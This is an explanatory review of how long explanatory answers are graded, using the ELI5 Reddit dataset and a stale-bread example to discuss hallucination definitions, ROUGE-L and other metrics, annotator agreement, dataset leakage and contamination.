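# Evaluating long explanatory answers for hallucination and explanation quality, with ELI5 as a benchmark

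## Why is an explanation harder to grade than a fact?

Long-form question answering means answering a question with one or more paragraphs of explanation instead of a word or phrase. It covers most of the "why" and "how" questions that people ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset that became the standard test of such answers. It contains about 270,000 questions with replies from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Graders must judge both whether an answer is true and whether it explains anything, and an answer can do one well and the other badly.

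Questions with a short fact for an answer, known as factoid questions, pose much less of a problem. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test with over 100,000 questions, set the pattern for grading them. Each question in its evaluation sets comes with at least three human answers. Exact match gives a system credit only if its answer is identical to one of these, ignoring punctuation and articles. Word-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

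F1 = 2 × (words in common) ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the system answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives zero. F1 ignores the article, which leaves four words in the answer and two in the reference. Two words match, so F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.67. If a question has several references, the highest F1 counts, and the system's final score is the average over all questions.

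*SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's and reported 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches were like the monsoon example, where one answer included an extra phrase but there was no real disagreement. The method works because a factoid question has few valid answers, all of them short, so three references come close to covering them. Newer graders are more forgiving about wording but still rely on reference answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) uses language models as graders, gives them the reference answers as their only evidence, and instructs them to accept equivalent wording. Another prompt in the paper tells the grader to ignore errors in details that the question does not ask about. That is sensible when the answer is a date, but details make up most of an explanation.

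### What changes when the answer is a paragraph

Answers average about three words in SQuAD 2.0 and about 130 in ELI5. No list of reference answers can be complete at that length. Fan and colleagues found that 63% of ELI5 questions had at least one reply, besides the reference answer, with enough upvotes from forum users to count as valid.

A long answer can also be partly right, which a grade of right or wrong can't show. The 2019 study's own best system wrote answers that were relevant to the question 84% of the time but fully accurate only 19% of the time, because a relevant answer could still contain a false statement.

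An answer can also contain true sentences that don't help explain anything. Asked how jellyfish function without brains, one forum user mentions that they are over 95% water, which doesn't explain how an animal manages without a brain. Someone who asked what a trip through Jupiter would be like was advised to read a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Other sentences contain no factual claim to check. A reply about air conditioning includes the remark that one possible arrangement "seems like a bad way to design anything", which is a hedged opinion. Analogies are similarly hard to grade because they can be helpful or misleading, but "true" and "false" describe them poorly.

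### The stale-bread question

One question printed in the appendix of the ELI5 paper shows most of these problems at once. Why do Oreos soften when they get stale, while most other foods, such as bread, harden? The forum's answer is that it depends on how the moisture in the food compares with the moisture in the air. An Oreo is drier than air, so it gains moisture and softens; a loaf is moister than air, so it loses moisture and dries up. The writer adds a kitchen tip, which is to store a slice of bread with cookies to keep them fresh. (By the answer's own logic this would soften an Oreo faster. The tip makes sense for chewy cookies, which go stale by drying.)

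The storage tests in *Delayed Quality Deterioration of Low-Moisture Cereal-Based Snack* support the half of the answer about Oreos. As biscuits in an ordinary zipper bag took up moisture, their hardness fell from about 10.0 to 6.1 newtons.

The trouble is in the bread half. *The Complexities of Bread Staling* (Mercer, 2017) describes drying as the common but mistaken explanation. Raw starch has an orderly, crystalline structure. At about 60 to 65°C in the oven, it loses that order, absorbs water and softens. As the bread cools and sits, the starch molecules gradually line up again and the crumb firms. Food scientists call this process retrogradation, and it happens even if the loaf loses no water. *On Food and Cooking* (McGee, 2004) reports that the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Boussingault showed in 1852 that hermetically sealed bread still goes stale, and that reheating it to 60°C reverses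 the change.

Modern measurements also show that bread can become much firmer while losing little moisture. In *Impact of Storing Condition on Staling and Microbial Spoilage Behavior of Bread*, Alpers, Kerpes and colleagues (2021) stored wheat loaves for ten days. Bread in a plastic bag at room temperature lost only 3.5 percentage points of moisture, yet its firmness rose to 390% of the starting value. In a plastic bag in the fridge, it lost slightly less moisture and its firmness rose to 424%. But bread in a paper bag lost 10.3 points and firmed faster than bread in plastic at the same temperature, so drying does contribute to staling and the forum answer is partly right.

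Retrogradation also doesn't fully explain why bread goes stale. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Mechanism Underlying the Increase in Bread Hardness*, sealed five Chinese brands of bread and kept them at room temperature. Over two weeks, all of them hardened, by 71% to 323%, while the amount of retrograded starch, measured by its resistance to an enzyme, stayed flat or fell slightly. They attribute the hardening to a looser ordering of the starch, and partly to water evaporation. In *Bread Staling*, a review of a decade of research, Fadda, Sanguinetti and colleagues give the central role to retrogradation and the movement of water within the bread, and add that nobody has fully explained the process. A careful writer should therefore claim at most that starch is the main reason.

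Here are two answers that a language model might give. Answer A repeats the forum:

> An Oreo is drier than the air, so it takes in water and turns soft. Bread is moister than the air, so it loses water and goes hard.

Answer B is closer to the science:

> Cookies come out of the oven with almost no water in them, which is why they snap. Left out, they absorb water from the air and soften. Bread firms up mainly because its starch slowly returns to a stiffer, more orderly structure in the days after baking, even in a sealed bag. An unwrapped loaf also dries out, which hardens it further.

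Both answers score zero on exact match against the forum's reply. On word-level F1 against the same reply, Answer A scores 0.41 and Answer B scores 0.29, so the less accurate answer scores higher. Much of the overlap in both cases comes from words like "it", "and" and "in".

### Hallucination, factuality, grounding and completeness

Four terms help describe what is wrong with each answer. Factuality is whether an answer is true. Grounding is whether the documents a system received or cites support the answer, regardless of whether those documents are correct. If the forum's reply is the only document, Answer A is well grounded but wrong about the main cause of staling. Answer B is more factual, but its claims about starch are ungrounded because the forum's reply doesn't mention starch. If the system had received Mercer's article instead, the grounding verdicts on the bread half would change,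 even though the answers would be the same.

Even the falsehood in Answer A is hard to locate. An unwrapped loaf in a dry kitchen does lose water and go hard. The mistake is in the opening sentence and in the word "so", which makes drying the whole reason. A grader who splits the answer into separate facts, a step called claim extraction, may accept every fact in the bread sentence and miss the faulty explanation that joins them.

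Hallucination, in the broad sense, is content stated as fact that is false or has no support, but studies define it differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input it received. A false statement does not count if some part of the training data supports it. By this definition, a model that learned the drying theory from forum posts and repeats it in Answer A has a factuality problem but is not hallucinating. The distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is unsure, but declining does not give it correct information about bread. However, few outsiders can inspect a model's training data, and a reader who believes Answer A is misinformed either way.

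In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to fit the competing definitions into one scheme. An evaluator first specifies a reference world, which is whatever counts as the truth for the task (a source document, a database, the facts of the real world), and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in the answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. If the reference world is food science, Answer A contains a hallucination, provided the evaluator counts "it's all about moisture" as a claim. If the reference world is the forum's reply, Answer A contains none, and Answer B's statement about starch in a sealed bag is unknown or, on a strict reading of the reply, false. Liu and colleagues also want evaluators to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", and to mark claims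 that nobody can evaluate as unknown rather than as hallucinations. The scheme does not settle which reference world is right, but it makes each study's choice explicit, which helps readers judge whether two studies' hallucination rates are as comparable as they look.

An answer is complete if it covers everything the question needs. The Oreo question has two halves, so an answer that explained only the bread could be entirely true and still not answer the question. *Beyond Precision* (2026) points out that most work on long answers has measured the share of claims that evidence supports, which does not capture whether important information is missing. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adds that a checklist of facts, even one that includes the missing facts, cannot express their order or how they belong together. Order matters in the bread example because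 starch softens in the oven and stiffens afterwards. An answer that reversed these steps would mention both but fail to explain why bread stiffens.

### Comparing answers, and comparing graders

One way to avoid these difficulties is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. Fan and colleagues showed crowdworkers a question with answers from two sources and asked them to choose one, considering both readability and accuracy. Three people judged each pair. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million pairwise preferences in *LFQA-HP-1M* because they considered comparing two answers generally less demanding than scoring one. In one large source, preferences are inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange rather than from direct comparisons, assuming that a later comment with a higher score is the better one.

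Preferences are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the record shows only which answer a person chose. Someone might pick Answer A because it is short, or Answer B because they have seen bread go stale in a sealed bag. It therefore helps to measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different people choose the same answer.

Raw percentages flatter the graders, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

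kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two graders each prefer the first answer half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than that. A kappa of 0.4 means they agree on 70% of pairs, which shows a real but modest shared standard, and 0.8 means 90%, which researchers usually regard as strong agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of graders. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead and can treat small differences on a rating scale as less serious than large ones, but its values are interpreted in much the same way.

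The same kappa can correspond to very different percentages of agreement. If two graders each call 90% of answers acceptable, they would agree on 82% by chance, so agreeing on 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. For this reason some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which is steadier when one label dominates. Jahan and colleagues used it when five people sorted prompts into long-form questions and everything else. They got 0.65 in a first round and 0.55 in a second with harder examples, so people can disagree even about what counts as a long-form question.

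### What the sentences in an answer are for

Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, compared the structure of long answers from three sources. Reddit users wrote the ELI5 answers. Trained annotators wrote the WebGPT answers after searching the web, using questions taken from ELI5. The Natural Questions answers are existing Wikipedia paragraphs matched to Google searches. Crowdworkers first removed question-answer pairs in which the question was faulty or the answer did not properly address it. Linguistics students then assigned one of six roles to each sentence in the remaining answers, with three students labeling each sentence.

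| Role of the sentence | ELI5 | WebGPT | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: the main answer, often enough by itself | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Answer: explains or elaborates on the summary | 30% | 28% | 21% |
| Auxiliary: related information the question did not ask for | 18% | 26% | 39% |
| Example | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Organizational: tells the reader how the answer will proceed | 1% | 3% | 0.4% |
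| Miscellaneous: sources, limits, feelings, pointers elsewhere | 10% | 0% | 0.1% |

Xu and colleagues write that around half of the sentences do something other than answer the question directly, though their own counts are a little lower, at 42% for ELI5, 37% for WebGPT and 44% for Natural Questions. The study included only answers of three to fifteen sentences, which excluded 42% of the ELI5 sample.

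A sentence's role affects how much an error in it matters. An error in the summary ruins an answer, but the explanation still holds if the error is in an auxiliary sentence, such as the forum's tip about storing bread with cookies. Examples are often hypothetical. One reply about bias in the news describes an imaginary world where the right wants taxes 1% lower and the left wants them 1% higher, which nobody could check against an encyclopedia. A score that weights every sentence equally doesn't account for these differences.

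Weighting sentences by role would require people to agree on the roles, and the students agreed only moderately on human-written answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44. They often disagreed about whether a sentence was part of the answer or auxiliary, which amounts to disagreeing about what a complete answer has to contain. On answers written by a 2021 language model, kappa fell to 0.31. Crowdworkers also agreed less about whether a question and its answer formed a valid pair when the model wrote the answer (0.26) than when a person did (0.51). Current models write far more coherently, so the 0.31 and 0.26 may reflect the muddled prose of 2021 models more than machine-written answers in general.

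## What is in ELI5, and how sound is it as a test?

Two of the three sets of answers that Xu, Li and Choi compared were replies to ELI5 questions, and much other research on long answers depends on the same dataset. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, reviewed 52 question-answering datasets and listed only ELI5 as long-form. ELI5's flaws therefore affect a large part of what researchers know about grading explanations.

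### Building the dataset

Fan and colleagues started with threads posted on the ELI5 forum up to July 2018. They chose it because its users are supposed to write self-contained answers in simple language. They kept a question if it and at least one of its replies had a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of two or more. This left about 272,000 questions, and they used the highest-scoring reply to each as the reference answer.

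This low bar ensures that at least one person besides the author read the thread and approved of it, but nobody checked the facts. The top reply also only has to outscore the others in its thread. One test question on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and AI models, asks why water at room temperature feels colder than air. The top reply has a score of 5 and the runner-up has 2, so a few votes decided which became the reference.

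Votes carry some information about quality. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked experts in seven fields to compare pairs of forum replies to the same question. The experts preferred the reply with more votes 62.4% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

Fan and colleagues also wanted systems to base their answers on evidence. In early experiments, they found that Wikipedia covered too few of the topics, so they turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For each question they collected the 100 most relevant pages, excluding Reddit. These pages held roughly 200,000 words per question, far more than the models of 2019 could read. To shorten the text, they split it into sentences, picked the 15 that best matched the question, added the sentence before and after each one, and joined them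 into a "support document" averaging 858 words.

They matched sentences to questions with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a way of comparing texts by the words they share. Rare words count for more than common ones. In its usual form, each word in a text gets a weight:

weight = (times the word occurs in the text) × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

In a collection of 272,000 questions, a word in half of them gets a weight of 0.69 per use, and a word in 27 of them gets 9.2. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. It is 0 if they have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

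Fan and colleagues also used TF-IDF to divide the dataset. Developers train a system on one set of questions, tune it on a second (the validation set) and measure its final performance on a third (the test set). If the same question appears in the training and test sets, a system can do well by repeating a memorized answer. Fan and colleagues therefore compared every pair of questions and drew the validation and test sets from those with no close match. The final split has 237,000 questions for training, 10,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing.

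### What the questions and answers look like

ELI5 questions average 42 words, compared with about 10 in SQuAD 2.0, because people often add a paragraph about what they want to know or what they already assume. Some of those assumptions are false, which causes problems for graders. In ELI5, 44.8% of questions are "why" questions and 27.1% are "how" questions, while only 1.4% of SQuAD 2.0 questions are "why" questions. Even the "what" questions in ELI5 tend to need a paragraph to answer, since many ask for the difference between two things. A typical answer has six or seven sentences.

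To check whether the questions were answerable, Fan and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen training questions with their reference answers and support documents. They judged that 94.5% of the reference answers fully addressed the question, and that 90.2% also explained the answer. The support document contained a complete answer in 65% of cases and at least some relevant information in 92%.

The 94.5% mainly reflects whether the reference answers dealt with every part of the question, not whether they were true. The researchers were not specialists in every topic, and the support documents they worked from lacked a complete answer about a third of the time. The forum's reply about Oreos and bread would probably have passed because it covers the whole question, even though it is wrong about the main cause of staling. In its description of the dataset, Hugging Face warns against treating the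 replies as ground truth, since they are the opinions of Reddit users. It adds that they probably reflect a Western perspective because most of Reddit's audience is in the United States and Europe.

The replies that failed the check are unusable as references. A 40-year-old who had to buy a games console for Christmas asked how the main ones differ, and the reply begins "If he is 7 go for the Wii". Someone else asked why a person whose rib breaks during CPR can sue the rescuer. The respondent changes their mind partway through and ends by apologizing that the reply has become useless. If the test set has the same failure rate as the sample, about 1,400 of its 25,000 reference answers don't properly answer the question.

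The support documents are also short and often leave out material that a system needs to answer the question. Fan and colleagues extracted 500 passages for each of 1,000 questions and searched them for the sentences closest in wording to the reference answer. Fewer than 9% of those sentences came from the 20 passages that TF-IDF ranked highest, and for most questions at least one came from the 100 ranked lowest.

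### The first human results

The 2019 study compared answers from several systems with the reference answers. Its extractive model copied five sentences from the support document, while its best generative model generated new text. Crowdworkers preferred the reference answer in at least 85.5% of comparisons with each system.

The researchers also checked a smaller sample of answers against the support documents. The generative model's 19% accuracy rate comes from this check, in which the extractive model reached 40%. Yet crowdworkers who compared the two models' answers directly preferred the generative model's 57% of the time. The crowdworkers didn't have the support documents, and the extractive model's answers were relevant less often, at 68%.

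The generative model also reproduced the forum's habits. Its answer about why stomachs growl contradicts itself on whether the muscles are contracting, then ends with "Source: I am a gastroenterologist". Its answer to a question about dehumidifiers was that a humidifier heats the air. Failures like these are easy to spot, so the 2019 results are weak evidence of how well the same crowdworkers would have judged the fluent answers of later models.

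### The KILT version

Many later studies used a smaller version of the validation and test sets from *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), which combined eleven datasets into one benchmark where every system draws on the same copy of Wikipedia, saved in August 2019. ELI5 had no record of which Wikipedia pages supported its answers, so Petroni and colleagues hired crowdworkers to identify supporting passages. For each question, the workers saw four passages chosen by search systems and marked whether each contained enough evidence to answer it. A passage counted if at least two of three workers accepted it. The researchers then checked by hand the cases where the passage and the reference answer shared little wording.

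KILT includes only the ELI5 validation and test questions for which supporting evidence was found, which were 1,507 of 3,000 validation questions and 600 of 2,000 test questions. The reference answers for the test questions are secret, so developers submit their systems' answers to a public leaderboard for scoring.

The smaller version makes it possible to measure whether a system finds the right page, but the workers barely agreed on what counts as enough evidence. Their kappa was 0.1, compared with 0.3 on Natural Questions, whose answers are short. Half or more of the questions also dropped out because nobody found a suitable Wikipedia passage, so the remaining ones are those an encyclopedia can answer. Fan and colleagues, however, had turned to the wider web because Wikipedia was too narrow for the forum's questions.

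There is also some confusion about which dataset "ELI5" refers to, because the copies in circulation differ in size:

| Version | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described by Fan and colleagues | 237,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Hugging Face copy, ELI5 forum only | 272,634 | 9,812 | 24,512 |
| KILT, by Petroni and colleagues | 272,634 | 1,507 | 600 |

The Hugging Face copy includes posts up to August 2019, a year past the paper's cutoff, and adds separate sets of questions from the forums r/askscience and r/AskHistorians. So two studies that report results "on ELI5" may have used different questions.

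### Repeated questions

People on the forum often ask the same questions, and TF-IDF missed most of the repeats. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, discovered this while investigating their own system, which then topped the KILT leaderboard. The system was supposed to search Wikipedia and base its answers on the pages it found. When they replaced those pages with random ones, the quality of the answers hardly changed, so they suspected that many of the questions were also in its training data.

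To find out, the researchers took 300 KILT validation questions and retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each. Their search model had learned to group questions by meaning, so it could match questions with few words in common. Three crowdworkers then rated each pair as approximately the same question, different questions on a similar topic, or unrelated. The researchers used the majority rating and checked the results by hand.

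Each validation question was paired with seven training questions. For 81% of the validation questions, at least one of the seven was a paraphrase, and every validation question had at least one training question on a similar topic. Overall, 39.5% of the pairs were paraphrases, an average of nearly three per validation question.

The raters' agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29. This matters because one positive rating among seven pairs is enough to count a validation question as repeated. If the final ratings wrongly accepted 5% of pairs, a question with no real paraphrase would have a 30% chance of appearing to have one. The hand check reduces this risk, and the average of nearly three paraphrases per question makes it unlikely that stray errors produced the whole result. But the exact share of repeated questions depends on how similar two questions must be to count as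 the same.

Other methods give lower figures. Krishna and colleagues also ran a classifier trained to recognize duplicate questions on Quora. It found a paraphrase for 46% of the same 300 questions, though it often missed pairs that were worded very differently. Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021), in *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, compared the questions in the Hugging Face copy using another model of sentence meaning. They also found substantial overlap, but less than Krishna and colleagues had. They measured similarity automatically instead of asking people whether two questions were the same, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

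TF-IDF missed the paraphrases because it compares words, not meanings. "Why does bread go stale?" and "What makes an old loaf turn hard?" have a similarity of zero because they share no words. "Why does bread go moldy?" shares four of its five words with the first question but asks about something else. Picking test questions with low TF-IDF similarity selects for unusual wording, and any repeats that remain are ones TF-IDF can't detect. Fan and colleagues checked for memorization in 2019 and found that their model scored about the same on validation questions whether or not these resembled training questions, but they also measured resemblance with TF-IDF.

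It is less clear how much the overlap inflates results. Krishna and colleagues' system ranked the correct Wikipedia page first for 14.0% of the repeated questions and 5.3% of the others, so repeats made searching easier. Its answers had similar ROUGE-L scores on both groups, but ROUGE-L measures word overlap with reference answers and is a poor guide to quality. The comparison also includes fewer than 60 questions without a paraphrase.

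Krishna and colleagues suggested that dataset builders either search automatically for likely paraphrases and have people confirm and remove them, or reserve whole topics, such as sports, for testing. In either case, they recommended dividing the full collection again, because deleting repeats from the existing validation and test sets would leave too few questions.

Researchers tried versions of both. Mahapatra and colleagues describe a new edition of ELI5, still in preparation in 2021, from which the original team had removed most questions above a certain similarity, leaving much less overlap. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5-Category* describes a version in which three students at Georgetown University reserved whole topics instead. They used the forum's question tags to divide the data, with "Culture" for validation, "Engineering" for testing and most of the other topics for training.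 They also made a second validation set from 2,375 questions tagged "Repost", which people had asked before. A system that does equally well on the two validation sets is probably not relying on memory.

Reserving topics also has drawbacks. A test with only engineering questions can't show how well a system explains history or biology. The tags also overlap. One "Engineering" question is about why old games run slowly on a new console, and similar questions could easily appear under "Technology", which is in the training set.

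### Models that have already read the forum

A different kind of overlap arose once developers began training language models on huge collections of public web text. Reddit threads are public, so this text may include ELI5 test questions and their reference answers, a problem known as contamination. Dividing ELI5 more carefully into training and test sets doesn't prevent it, because the model's general training may have included both.

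Researchers responded by collecting questions newer than the model's training data. Xu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 whose training data ended in June 2021, so they took questions from July to December of that year. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, tested a version of GPT-4 whose data ended in September 2021 and used questions posted between November 2022 and March 2023.

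On these new questions, experts preferred GPT-3's answers to highly upvoted human ones 61.8% of the time in the 2023 study, and GPT-4's answers to the top-voted ones 80.7% of the time in the 2024 study. In 2019, by contrast, the reference answer won at least 85.5% of comparisons. The 2023 and 2024 studies used different questions and experts, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress precisely. But a method that scores an answer by its similarity to the top-voted reply now rewards it for resembling an answer that experts often consider worse than a model's.

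Newer questions don't entirely remove the problem. If most validation questions from 2018 had a paraphrase elsewhere in the dataset, many questions from 2021 or 2023 probably repeat older ones in the model's training data. Chatbots may also have written some of the newer replies. Sachdeva and colleagues' collection period began in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they ran the replies through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged none, though they acknowledge that such detectors have limits. Their questions may also be in the training data of any model trained on web text gathered after March 2023.

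### Is the original dataset still available?

Collecting more questions became harder in 2023. On April 18, according to Archive Team, a group that preserves websites, Reddit announced new restrictions on automated access to its posts. On May 1 it banned Pushshift, the independent archive of Reddit posts that supplied the text for Hugging Face's copy of ELI5. Hugging Face now labels the dataset "defunct" and says the source data is unavailable.

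Most of the text has survived in the KILT version of ELI5. Hugging Face's *kilt_tasks* page, which Meta's AI division maintains, stored it as data files that don't depend on Pushshift, and the page was still online in April 2025. This version includes the 272,634 training questions with their replies, as well as the smaller validation and test sets. It can't fully replace the original because it lacks the original's 25,000-question test set and has evidence from Wikipedia instead of the web.

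A researcher could probably rebuild the rest with effort. The Community Data Science Collective (CDSC) reports that the Arctic Shift project distributes both the old Pushshift archive and newer Reddit posts. Using this data may carry legal risk, however. Hugging Face describes the licensing status of the original ELI5 as unclear because it depends on the legal status of the Pushshift data. The KILT copy has a permissive MIT license, but Reddit or its users may still have rights over the posts.

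### How researchers use ELI5 now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers still used ELI5 questions, often as raw material for other datasets and for training. In 2026, Jahan and colleagues assembled a preference dataset that draws on a collection of Reddit votes, which includes 24,331 questions from the ELI5 forum. They also used those questions to test an automatic filter for long-form questions. A language model classified 20,048 of them with full confidence, labeling 95.9% of these as long-form. Jahan and colleagues count the other 4.1% as mistakes, although some questions on the forum may have short answers.

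*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on 10,444 ELI5 questions and tested them on another 1,056. In the main method, a model writes several answers to each question, and a second model, PrefBERT, scores each one against the reference answer. The first model then learns to produce answers more like the high-scoring ones. GPT-4 graded the final results from 1 to 5.

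Li and colleagues also trained models to imitate the reference answers directly, using a mixture of ELI5 and two other datasets. For a model with 3 billion parameters, this lowered the average grade on ELI5 questions from 3.90 to 2.19. Its grades fell much less on the other two datasets, from 3.75 to 3.32 on one and from 2.88 to 2.21 on the other. The drop on ELI5 doesn't prove that the forum's explanations are bad, because GPT-4 may give lower grades to Reddit's casual style. Training with PrefBERT, which used the same reference answers only for scoring, raised the grade on ELI5 questions to 4.09.

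## Can an answer be graded by comparing it with a reference answer?

Li and colleagues' PrefBERT is a recent example of grading against a reference answer. Fan and colleagues judged accuracy the same way in 2019, although they also wanted answers to be relevant, fluent and coherent. The calculation always gives the same result when repeated, and it takes little human effort because forum users have already written the references. By contrast, the experts who compared answers for Xu and colleagues in 2023 needed 15 to 30 minutes per question.

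### How ROUGE-L works

Fan and colleagues used ROUGE, a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for grading summaries. The KILT leaderboard uses one member of the family, ROUGE-L. It is based on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appear in both in the same order. Other words may come in between. Dividing the number of words in the LCS by the length of each text gives two figures, which F1 combines:

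recall = LCS ÷ words in the reference

precision = LCS ÷ words in the answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line simplifies to 2 × LCS ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference). This is the word-level F1 used for SQuAD, except that matching words count only if they appear in the same order in both texts.

Here is the score for one sentence from each of the two answers about stale bread, with the forum's sentence on bread as the reference:

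| Source | Sentence | Words | LCS | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Loaf of bread? More moist than air, it loses moisture and dries up. | 13 | | |
| Answer A | Bread is moister than the air, so it loses water and goes hard. | 13 | 6 | 0.46 |
| Answer B | Bread firms up mainly because its starch slowly returns to a stiffer, more orderly structure in the days after baking, even in a sealed bag. | 25 | 2 | 0.11 |

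Answer A shares the words "bread", "than", "air", "it", "loses" and "and" with the reference answer. Answer B shares only "bread" and "more", so the sentence with the better explanation gets less than a quarter of the score. Answer B's other sentence about bread mentions drying but still scores only 0.17.

As with word-level F1, matching "it" or "and" counts as much as matching any other word, while "moisture" and "water" don't match at all. Mahapatra and colleagues call this equal weighting a main weakness of word-overlap scores, since a few words usually carry most of the information. A single word can also reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its score much. A copy of the forum's sentence that said the bread "never loses moisture" would contradict the reference but still score 0.96.

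### High scores for nonsense

Krishna and colleagues wanted to know what counts as a good ROUGE-L score on ELI5. They scored some "answers" that made no attempt to answer the question, and they also scored human answers against each other. The questions had 12 human answers on average, and each system's answer was credited with its best match among them. These are the results on the KILT validation set, multiplied by 100 as is usual:

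| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, a system that searches Wikipedia before writing | 16.1 |
| A random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another system that searches Wikipedia | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The researchers' own system | 24.4 |
| The human answer that best matches another human answer | 26.2 |
| The best match among answers to seven similar training questions | 28.5 |

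Copying the question five times scored higher than both of the earlier systems. The researchers' own system scored higher than the longest human answer, but volunteers who compared the two side by side usually preferred the human one. Asked which answered the question better, they chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and called the rest ties. On factual correctness, they chose the human answer 76% of the time and the system's 2%, though this came from only 86 ratings.

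Roy (2021), in *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering*, a summary for Google's research blog, writes that random answers and copied questions beat both RAG and BART + DPR. On the validation set, copied questions did beat both, but random answers only matched RAG. On the test set, neither beat BART + DPR. Even so, a score that places a copied question within about a point of a real human answer can't measure whether a system explains anything.

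The human scores might also be higher if the answers had been written independently. People on the forum can read the replies already posted and may try to add something different, which lowers the overlap between their answers. But the volunteers judged the same kind of human answer and clearly disagreed with ROUGE-L's ranking of it below the system's.

### Why length and style raise the score

A longer answer has more chances to include words such as "the", "of" and "because" in the same order as the reference. The extra words also lower precision, but F1 still rises if the share of them that extend the match is more than half of the current F1. At a score of 24.4, which is an F1 of 0.244 multiplied by 100, F1 rises if one in every eight added words extends the match.

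Krishna and colleagues measured the effect of length by cutting their system's answers short. The full answers averaged 187 tokens (words or parts of words) and scored 24.4. The first half of each answer scored 23.4, and the first tenth scored 17.4. Repeating the first tenth to full length raised its score only to 18.2, so length helps mainly when the added words are varied.

The researchers suspected that their system led partly because its answers were longer. They couldn't get the competing systems' answers from the leaderboard, but sample answers from a public demo of a BART model averaged only 59 words. Their model also scored below the BART and RAG systems on a dialogue task with one-sentence replies.

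Style affects the score because forum replies resemble each other even when their topics differ. A random training answer shares casual phrases and common words with the reference, which helps explain how it can score 16.2 without being about the question. Systems trained on the forum learn these habits too. When asked why almost all boats are white, Krishna and colleagues' system added a note beginning "Edit: I forgot to mention" and referred to "the other answers", although there weren't any. Copied questions score well for a different reason, which is that they contain names and topic words that the reference is likely to repeat.

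After the comparison, some volunteers told the researchers that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually drifted off topic. ROUGE-L does little to detect this drift, because an off-topic paragraph can still contain common words in the same order as the reference answer.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) was designed to give credit for paraphrases. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU, an overlap score, ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects both the word and its context, so "imported" can match "foreign". It pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the answer and averages the similarities to get recall. Pairing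 each word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference gives precision, and F1 combines the two. In tests on 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human ratings better than older scores did. But good explanations, unlike good translations, may differ in content from the reference. Matching "water" with "moisture" helps Answer A, but "starch" in Answer B still has no counterpart in the forum's reply.

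*BLEURT* (2020) describes a score that a model learns from human ratings. Its developers first trained a language model on sentences from Wikipedia paired with altered copies. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) lists the alterations: dropping words, replacing words with a model's guesses, and translating a sentence into another language and back. The model learned to predict how ROUGE, BERTScore and other measures would score each copy against its original, and whether one sentence followed from the other. *MISMATCH* (2023) gives the number of these examples as 1.8 million and notes that researchers use BLEURT mainly for translation. The developers then trained the model on human ratings for the task at hand, so BLEURT can learn that some changes of wording matter more than others. However, a model trained this way learns how well one text preserves the meaning of another,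 which doesn't help if the reference is wrong or if a different explanation is equally good.

### Testing the scores against human choices

In 2023, Xu and colleagues tested 12 automatic metrics on 3,478 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one overall. Their own experts had judged 129 of the pairs, 789 came from Krishna and colleagues' volunteers, and 2,560 came from tests of WebGPT, the OpenAI system that searches the web before it answers. The researchers counted a metric as correct on a pair if it gave the preferred answer the higher score.

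Three of the metrics compare an answer with references. Others score the answer alone, or how well it fits the question or the evidence. Xu and colleagues also trained models to imitate human choices, using 17,598 WebGPT comparisons. The table shows the accuracy of the three reference-based metrics, Longformer (the best trained model that needs no evidence documents), and a rule that always picks the longer answer.

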